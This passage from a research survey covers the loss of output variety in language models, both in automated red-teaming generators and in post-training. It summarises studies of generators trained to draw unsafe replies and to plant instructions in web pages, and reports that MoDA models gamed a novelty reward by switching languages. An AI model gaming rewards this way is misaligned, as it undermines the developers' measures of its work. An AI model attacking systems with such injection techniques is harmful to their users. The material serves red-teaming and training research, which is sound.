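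The 92% measures coverage of categories that people chose in advance, so a failure that fits none of them has no cell. The number of filled cells can also overstate the number of faults. If one style of attack works in all ten risk categories, it fills ten cells but may exploit a single weakness. *RainbowPlus* (2025), a successor, keeps many tests in each cell instead of one, which gives developers more training examples but doesn't add cells.

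### Separate goals and a reward for style

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, described OpenAI's approach. A model first lists many different goals, and a second model learns to write a test for each. It gets a separate reward for achieving the assigned goal, and another for staying close to an example test for that goal. In the multi-step versions, the generator writes several tests in a row, and each later test earns

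1 − (highest similarity to any earlier test in the sequence)

The last version removes the part of each embedding that reflects the goal, so the generator earns this reward by changing its style rather than its subject. Beutel and colleagues started from a model without safety guardrails because an ordinary aligned model might refuse. This choice largely rules out refusal as an explanation for their results.

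The table shows their results for tests meant to draw unsafe replies from GPT-4 Turbo. Distances are averages over pairs of tests.

| Method | Distance between tests | Distance in style | Any unsafe reply | Assigned goal achieved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting with one example | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% | not reported |
| Reward for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% | 0% |
| Novelty rewards (Hong and colleagues) | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% | 1% |
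| Goals, one test at a time | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% | 15% |
| Goals, several tests in a row | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% | 3% |
| Goals, several tests, style reward | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% | 3% |

A reward can cancel almost all the variety in a generator's prompts. The success-only generator's prompts contained hundreds of different goals, yet it wrote nearly the same test for all of them. The full method recovered over half the original distance, but its tests rarely achieved the goals because half of its success reward came from a general detector of unsafe text, which was easier to satisfy. Developers who planned their coverage by listing goals would have got much less coverage than they expected.

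In a second task, the generator hid instructions in web pages or other outside text that the target would read. Its only reward for success came from achieving the assigned goal. The success rate rose from 2% to between 32% and 42%, while the distance between tests fell only from 0.23 to about 0.20. The tasks differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that reinforcement learning need not destroy variety if success means something different for each prompt.

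### Narrowing in recent systems

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, found that an attacking model's tests became more alike during training. He trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to attack a smaller model that was learning to defend itself, and rewarded only success. After 24 updates in each of three runs, the average embedding distance between tests with the same goal was 61% to 63% of its starting value. The tests had also become longer, and longer tests tend to have more similar embeddings. Comparing tests of similar length raised the figures to between 68% and 72%. Stock refusals and other invalid tests made up at most 2.9% of the trained attacker's output, so they can't explain the fall.

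A program also sorted the successful tests into seven broad strategy families. One family grew from 14% of successes early in training to 63% at the end. But total successes rose from 541 to 5,616 from the same number of attempts, so five of the seven families had more successes at the end than at the start. The other two were rare throughout. By this count, the trained generator lost little coverage. Similarly, preference-tuned models wrote more repetitive programs but a larger number of distinct working ones. However, the families are very broad, and the share of near-duplicates rose from under 5% to between 13% and 21%.

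Making the wording more random doesn't solve the problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two methods of keeping the generator's token entropy high. One left the distance between tests at 0.30. The other raised it to 0.34 but cut the success rate from 84% to 73%, and the researchers read the tests and found mostly new versions of the same approach. They recommend rewarding differences in strategy instead.

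They also suspect that training a defender on narrow attacks leaves it vulnerable to other kinds. Their best defender cut the rate of successful attacks from 18.8% to 4.7% on one standard benchmark, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on a benchmark of jailbreaks in a different style. A rival training method reached 4.7% and 10.3% on the same two benchmarks. The methods differ in more than the variety of their attacks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

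Changing the defenders used in training may help more. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that OpenAI's attack generator often settled on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against one defender. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses created an incentive to vary its attacks. In a run with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others. Wallace and colleagues judged the variety of the finished system's attacks by reading them and give no coverage figure.

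*AutoPI* (2026) recommends reporting coverage alongside success rate, and notes that existing studies each measure diversity over their own set of strategies. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), for example, counts combinations of risk category and strategy, and found that coverage kept growing as its pipeline generated more samples. Because these sets differ, coverage percentages can't be compared across studies.

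### Alignment or the search objective?

The results so far suggest that the loss of variety comes mostly from the search objective. Gopher and GPT-2 were base models, and both produced less varied tests when researchers rewarded only success. Beutel and colleagues used a generator that had already learned to follow instructions, and its tests were varied until the researchers trained it to succeed. Reward maximisation causes the same loss of variety in ordinary post-training, where the reward is different.

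Alignment may still be partly responsible. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen a strategy that the generator tries at least occasionally, so an aligned generator that starts with fewer strategies might end with fewer. Tava's results are somewhat reassuring. Before training, his aligned generator had no successes in four of the seven families in 624 attempts, but it later succeeded regularly in three of those four. However, he had no base model to compare it with.

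A direct test would use three generators of the same size from one model family: a base model, its aligned version, and an aligned version without refusals. All three would get the same example tests in their prompts, since a base model may not follow instructions. Researchers would run each generator without further training, after training that rewards only success, and after training that rewards both success and novelty.

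Measuring coverage would require a target model with a known list of faults. Researchers could create such a model by training a harmless one to give a wrong answer in, say, 100 different situations, some common and some obscure. They would give each generator the same number of tests, count how many of the 100 faults it found, and record refusals separately.

If the problem is that alignment makes models repetitive, the base model will find more faults than the aligned model that doesn't refuse, and will keep its lead after training. If refusal is the problem, only the ordinary aligned model will fall behind. If the search objective is the problem, all three models will miss many of the faults after being trained for success alone, and the novelty reward will help them about equally.

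## Whether changed training methods restore variety without losing quality

Hong and colleagues kept a red-teaming generator's output varied by rewarding novelty, and developers could try something similar when they post-train a general-purpose model. Researchers have proposed changes to the reward, the preference data, the penalty and the prompts used in training. In small models, these changes usually raise diversity scores with little loss of measured quality. Far fewer experiments have tested whether a pipeline then solves more problems, and most of the gains reported are modest.

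### Changing the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues designed Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA) to fix the KL-penalised optimum, which keeps a rare correct answer rare relative to a common one. An answer counts as good if its reward reaches a chosen threshold. Training then replaces the reward of each good answer y with

R′(y) = R(z) + β ln[π_ref(z) / π_ref(y)]

where z is the good answer that the reference model gives most often. Rarer good answers get a larger bonus, just large enough to cancel the reference model's preference at the optimum.

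Suppose again that a base model solves a problem with a common method 9% of the time and with a rare one 1% of the time, and that both earn a reward of 1. With β = 0.01, MARA leaves the common method's reward at 1 and raises the rare one's to 1 + 0.01 × ln 9, or about 1.022. The odds at the optimum are then

9 × exp(−0.022/0.01) = 9 × 1/9 = 1

Each of the two methods gets a probability of about 50%, instead of 90% for one and 10% for the other, so a pipeline needs five samples rather than 29 for at least a 95% chance of seeing the one that had 10%. But the bonus is proportional to β, the KL penalty's coefficient, so it is zero in the many RLVR recipes that omit the penalty. Training also can't reward answers it doesn't sample, and an answer with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of groups of eight samples.

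In a simple test, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had to answer "1" or "2" at random. All but one of the ordinary training runs collapsed onto a single number. With MARA, many runs came close to an even split and were just as accurate.

The method is harder to apply to longer text because π_ref(y) is the probability of an exact wording, so the bonus rewards an unusual phrase as much as an unusual idea. This may explain why MARA increased variety in wording but not embedding diversity in a chat experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Two versions of MARA raised a word-sequence measure of variety to 0.54 and 0.57, from 0.51 for the same algorithm without it. Embedding diversity stayed at about 0.19 in all three, below the starting model's 0.22. Scores from a separate reward model rose from 1.28 to 1.45 and 1.60, so the gain in quality was clearer than the gain in variety.

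Inverse probability scaling, by Sinha and colleagues, changes the reward without using a reference model. It divides each sample's reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome:

scaled reward = reward / max(share of the group, ε)

The minimum ε stops one very rare outcome from dominating an update. If six of eight samples reach correct answer A, one reaches correct answer B and one is wrong, each A sample receives 1/0.75 = 1.33 and the B sample receives 1/0.125 = 8. Both answers receive 8 in total, so being common no longer gives A an advantage. In the idealised analysis, each outcome's probability ends up proportional to its reward.

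That works well when rewards are pass or fail, but less well when they are graded. If one excellent story scored 1 and a hundred mediocre ones scored 0.2 each, the excellent story would make up less than 5% of the output.

With this method, a small model found a much larger share of the valid answers to puzzles, but each of those puzzles has a short, complete list of valid answers. An ordinary mathematics problem has only one correct final answer, so scaling by final answer would divide every correct sample's reward by the same number. GRPO would then cancel the change completely, because it rescales rewards within each group. To encourage different solution methods, a developer would need a program or model that sorts solutions by method. The results were also sensitive to the settings. With ε = 0.2, coverage on one kind of puzzle was 18% with groups of four, 44% with 16, 26% with 32 and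 42% with 64.

### Choosing rarer answers as the preferred ones

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, leave the DPO training step alone and change the pairs it learns from. Their method, DivPO, builds each pair in three steps:

1. The model writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Answers near the top of the score range form a good pool, and those near the bottom form a bad pool.
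3. The rarest answer in the good pool becomes the preferred one, and the most common answer in the bad pool becomes the rejected one.

The parameter ρ sets the width of the pools as a percentage of the score range. At 0%, each pair consists of the best and worst answers, as in common DPO recipes. The method can measure rarity using the model's own probabilities, word counts or a model judge.

In one test, versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 10,000 personas, each with a first name, a birthplace and a job. The published score divides the number of different values by the number of valid outputs, which inflates the score of a model that produces few valid ones. To correct for this, the last column below multiplies the score by the number of valid outputs, averaged over the three attributes. "Online" training draws new samples as the model changes.

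| Model | Valid outputs | Share of values that are different | Different values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 46% | 24% | 1,100 |
| After DPO | 99% | 20% | 2,000 |
| After online DPO | 100% | 9% | 850 |
| After online DivPO | 100% | 54% | 5,400 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 100% | 1% | 120 |

DivPO produced about six times as many different values as online DPO, with a slightly higher reward-model score. Ordinary DPO also produced nearly twice as many different values as the starting model, because far more of its outputs were valid. However, the validity check covered only the format, so an invented city would have counted as another value.

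The improvement shrank in longer text. When the models listed five keywords for a story, DivPO at ρ = 30% scored 74.6% higher than DPO on variety and 6.4% lower on quality. When an unmodified Llama model turned the keywords into one-paragraph stories, the number of different words was only 15% higher. Lanchantin and colleagues cite synthetic data as a reason to want variety, but they measured only diversity and quality and did not train a student model on the output.

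### Changing the penalty

The KL penalty does two jobs. It keeps the model's text plausible under the reference model, and it keeps the model's own output spread out. Slocum and colleagues give each job its own weight in soft preference learning, which maximises

expected reward + α H(π) − β H(π, π_ref)

H(π) is the entropy of the model's answers. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, which is high when the model writes text that the reference model would rarely produce. (This α has nothing to do with typicality bias.) Setting α equal to β gives the ordinary objective. The optimum is

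π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(R(y)/α)

Raising α above β resembles raising the temperature, but it acts on whole answers instead of single tokens. So if an answer was more probable than a garbled version of itself, it stays more probable. Raising the token-level temperature does not guarantee this.

Other researchers replace reverse KL with forward KL, Σ π_ref(y) ln[π_ref(y)/π(y)]. If training cuts an answer's probability from 10% to 0.01%, that answer adds 0.69 to the forward KL but almost nothing to the reverse KL. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use forward KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average, in RLVR. During training, they keep reusing answers sampled from the starting model as a form of rehearsal. They report higher pass@1 and pass@k on mathematics and SQL, and less forgetting of other skills.

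GX-Chen and colleagues warn that forward KL does not guarantee variety either. The optimal policy under a forward KL penalty is β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to one. The table compares the odds of two answers under each objective, with β = 0.01 wherever there is a penalty.

| Objective | Equal rewards, reference odds 9 to 1 | Equal reference odds, rewards 1 and 0.9 |
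| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 9 to 1 | 22,000 to 1 |
| Soft preference learning, α = 2β | 3 to 1 | 148 to 1 |
| Forward KL penalty | 9 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| Inverse probability scaling, no penalty | 1 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| MARA, threshold at or below 0.9 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Forward KL helps preserve answers that score slightly lower, but it doesn't help correct answers that were rare to begin with. MARA makes both kinds as likely as any other answer above its quality threshold, even a better one, so a badly chosen threshold would fill the output with mediocre answers.

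A real model may never reach these optima. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when a model can't match the ideal distribution exactly, training with a small β favours the reachable distribution with the fewest errors, however narrow it is. Improving the target does not remove this pressure. Suppose the reference model uses ten correct methods equally often, and training can reach either a model that keeps all ten and is right 98% of the time, or one that keeps a single method and is right 99% of the time. The narrow model's KL divergence from the reference is larger by about ln 10, or 2.3, so training favours it when 2.3β is less than 0.01, or β is below about 0.004.

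Loosening the penalty can also reduce accuracy. According to Lanchantin and colleagues, an earlier comparison of divergences in DPO found that reverse KL gave the best accuracy and the least variety, while forward KL gave the most variety and lower accuracy. *SAGE* describes a similar pattern in RLVR, where weaker penalties often improve pass@k but can destabilise training or lower pass@1. The gains Li and colleagues report on both measures are therefore encouraging, but may not carry over to tasks without a reliable verifier.

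### Training the model to vary on request

A model that always varies its answers is a nuisance when a question has one right answer. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), from September, addresses this with a method called MoDA, in which a short label in the system prompt turns variety on. During training, the model answers each prompt six times, under the labels "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". Each answer earns

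quality reward + weight × gate × distance to the most similar other answer − penalties

The distance is computed from embeddings. The gate is 1 if the answer's quality reaches a threshold set from five answers by the starting model, and 0 otherwise, so a poor answer gets no reward for being different. Without the label, the model gives an ordinary single answer.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B without reasoning. The diversity scores are for open-ended chat prompts, and accuracy is the average over seven standard tests, without the role labels. DARLING is an earlier method that multiplies a quality score by a diversity score.

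| Model | Embedding distance | Vendi score | Classifier's diversity score | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 0.13 | 1.8 | 0.40 | 62.9% |
| DARLING, same training prompts | 0.20 | 2.3 | 0.43 | 57.9% |
| DivPO | 0.27 | 2.9 | 0.41 | 66.2% |
| MoDA | 0.48 | 4.4 | 0.47 | 73.2% |

MoDA's training rewarded embedding distance, so the first two columns favour it. The gain was much smaller on the classifier, which checks whether one answer implies another. About five sixths of the gain in accuracy came from two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag. With reasoning turned on, average accuracy rose by only one point, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 90% to 84%. The model may partly have learned to answer in the format the tests required.

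Novelty rewards encourage superficial solutions. During MoDA's development, models increased the distance between answers by switching languages, which lowered quality until the researchers added a penalty for switching. A version rewarded only for diversity became useless on the standard tests when the role labels were on. The gate and penalties block the crudest tricks but not subtler ones. Asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the starting model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. MoDA's six roles named six different books, but four of the titles contained "Night" or "Midnight". One of them, Michael Connelly's crime novel *The Night Fire*, does not often appear in such lists.

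The results with reasoning turned on raise the same suspicion. The average distance between answers to one chat prompt reached 0.91, which suggests many had little in common beyond the question. On NoveltyBench, a separate benchmark of open-ended questions, quality fell from 4.9 to 3.4. The method also did little to diversify proposals for new papers based on earlier ones. Without reasoning, embedding distance on that task rose only from 0.16 to 0.18, less than with DivPO, and quality fell slightly.

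*PRISM* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses random noise instead of labels. It collects solutions from several teacher models, picks a varied set of correct ones for each prompt, and fine-tunes a model on them while adding noise to the embeddings of a few special tokens in the prompt. Because the same prompt appears with different noise and different answers, the model can learn to vary its answer with the noise. *PRISM* changes SFT, the stage at which Olmo 3's Think models lost most of their variety. The remedies that modify preference tuning or reinforcement learning come too late to prevent that loss.

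On story prompts, PRISM raised the embedding diversity of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 30 to 41 and its quality score from 36 to 51. Verbalized Sampling, which only changes the prompt, reached 42 for diversity and 42 for quality. Part of PRISM's lead in quality comes from training on teachers' stories, since ordinary SFT alone raised quality to 44.

### Gains in search

Xu and colleagues also measured pass@k for Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics and code. The table shows the percentage of problems solved at least once in 64 samples for mathematics and 256 for code. NEFTune, an older method, adds noise only during training and does not select varied answers.

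| Benchmark | Ordinary SFT | NEFTune | PRISM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 76.6 | 78.2 | 79.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 65.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 23.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| HumanEval | 93.3 | 94.5 | 95.1 |
| MBPP | 90.0 | 90.9 | 91.0 |

PRISM beat ordinary SFT on five of the six benchmarks, but NEFTune achieved most of the same gains. The largest difference between PRISM and NEFTune, on AIME 2024, amounts to one problem out of 30.

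With soft preference learning, which uses a modified penalty, Slocum and colleagues needed about a third fewer samples than with ordinary DPO on the hardest GSM8K problems. With 128 samples, it did 10% better than DPO on those problems. When they raised the DPO model's temperature, the lead fell to 4% and the saving in samples to 17%. Raising the temperature, which requires no retraining, therefore provided at least half of the benefit.

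Drug discovery is another practical test, because pipelines must find as many different high-scoring molecules as possible with a limited number of expensive evaluations. GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT, a standard reinforcement learning method for small models that write molecules as text. On one task, the average yield rose from 6,569 molecules to 6,834, but the number of structurally distinct groups fell from 67 to 59. At a stricter quality threshold on the same task, Sinha and colleagues found 1,580 molecules with inverse probability scaling and 418 with REINVENT alone. However, GX-Chen and colleagues found 1,614 with REINVENT alone, so a weak baseline may explain much of the gain from inverse probability scaling.

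None of these experiments trained a student on the more varied output. Whether any of the methods improves synthetic data is therefore still unknown.

### Cost and scale

Judging whether answers differ adds work to every training step. Comparing all pairs in a group of 64 takes 2,016 comparisons per prompt, which would require a lot of compute with a large model as judge. Embeddings require much less, because the model processes each answer only once. Using a large judge may not help, either. In the keyword test, DivPO raised the number of different words by 35% when it used the model's own probabilities to find rare answers, by 16% when it used word counts, and by only 2% when it used a 405-billion-parameter judge.

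A more serious doubt is that the results may not carry over to large models. The experiments used language models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters, and most were trained in short runs on narrow tasks. The formulas for the optimum do not depend on model size, but a frontier model's post-training combines many rewards and stages, and a later stage could undo the gain from an earlier one. Instruct-line Olmo 3 models regained variety during SFT and then lost it again.

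Frontier laboratories have published work on such methods. Most of DivPO's developers worked at Meta, but their paper describes experiments on an existing Llama model rather than the training of a released one. Beutel and colleagues describe OpenAI's use of rewards for variety to train its red-teaming generators. These are specialised internal tools, so their developers can accept a loss of general quality that would be unacceptable in a chat assistant.

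### A matched pair of models

Slocum and colleagues came close to the right experiment by training two models from the same starting point on the same data and changing only the objective. A decisive version would use a much stronger starting model and test both trained models in complete pipelines. Researchers would repeat each training run several times and choose the strength of the remedy on a separate set of problems. They would also give the ordinary model its best temperature and a well-designed prompt, since these alternatives require no retraining.

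Both models would then write synthetic data from the same seeds, and student models trained on each dataset would be tested on problems that include rare types. Both would also search for solutions that a proof checker can verify, with equal token budgets ranging from enough for one attempt to enough for thousands. If the remedy beats the ordinary model only at its default settings, developers can keep their current training method and improve their prompts. If it finds more solutions at large budgets but lowers single-answer accuracy, a laboratory could keep a separate model for sampling or use a switch like MoDA's.
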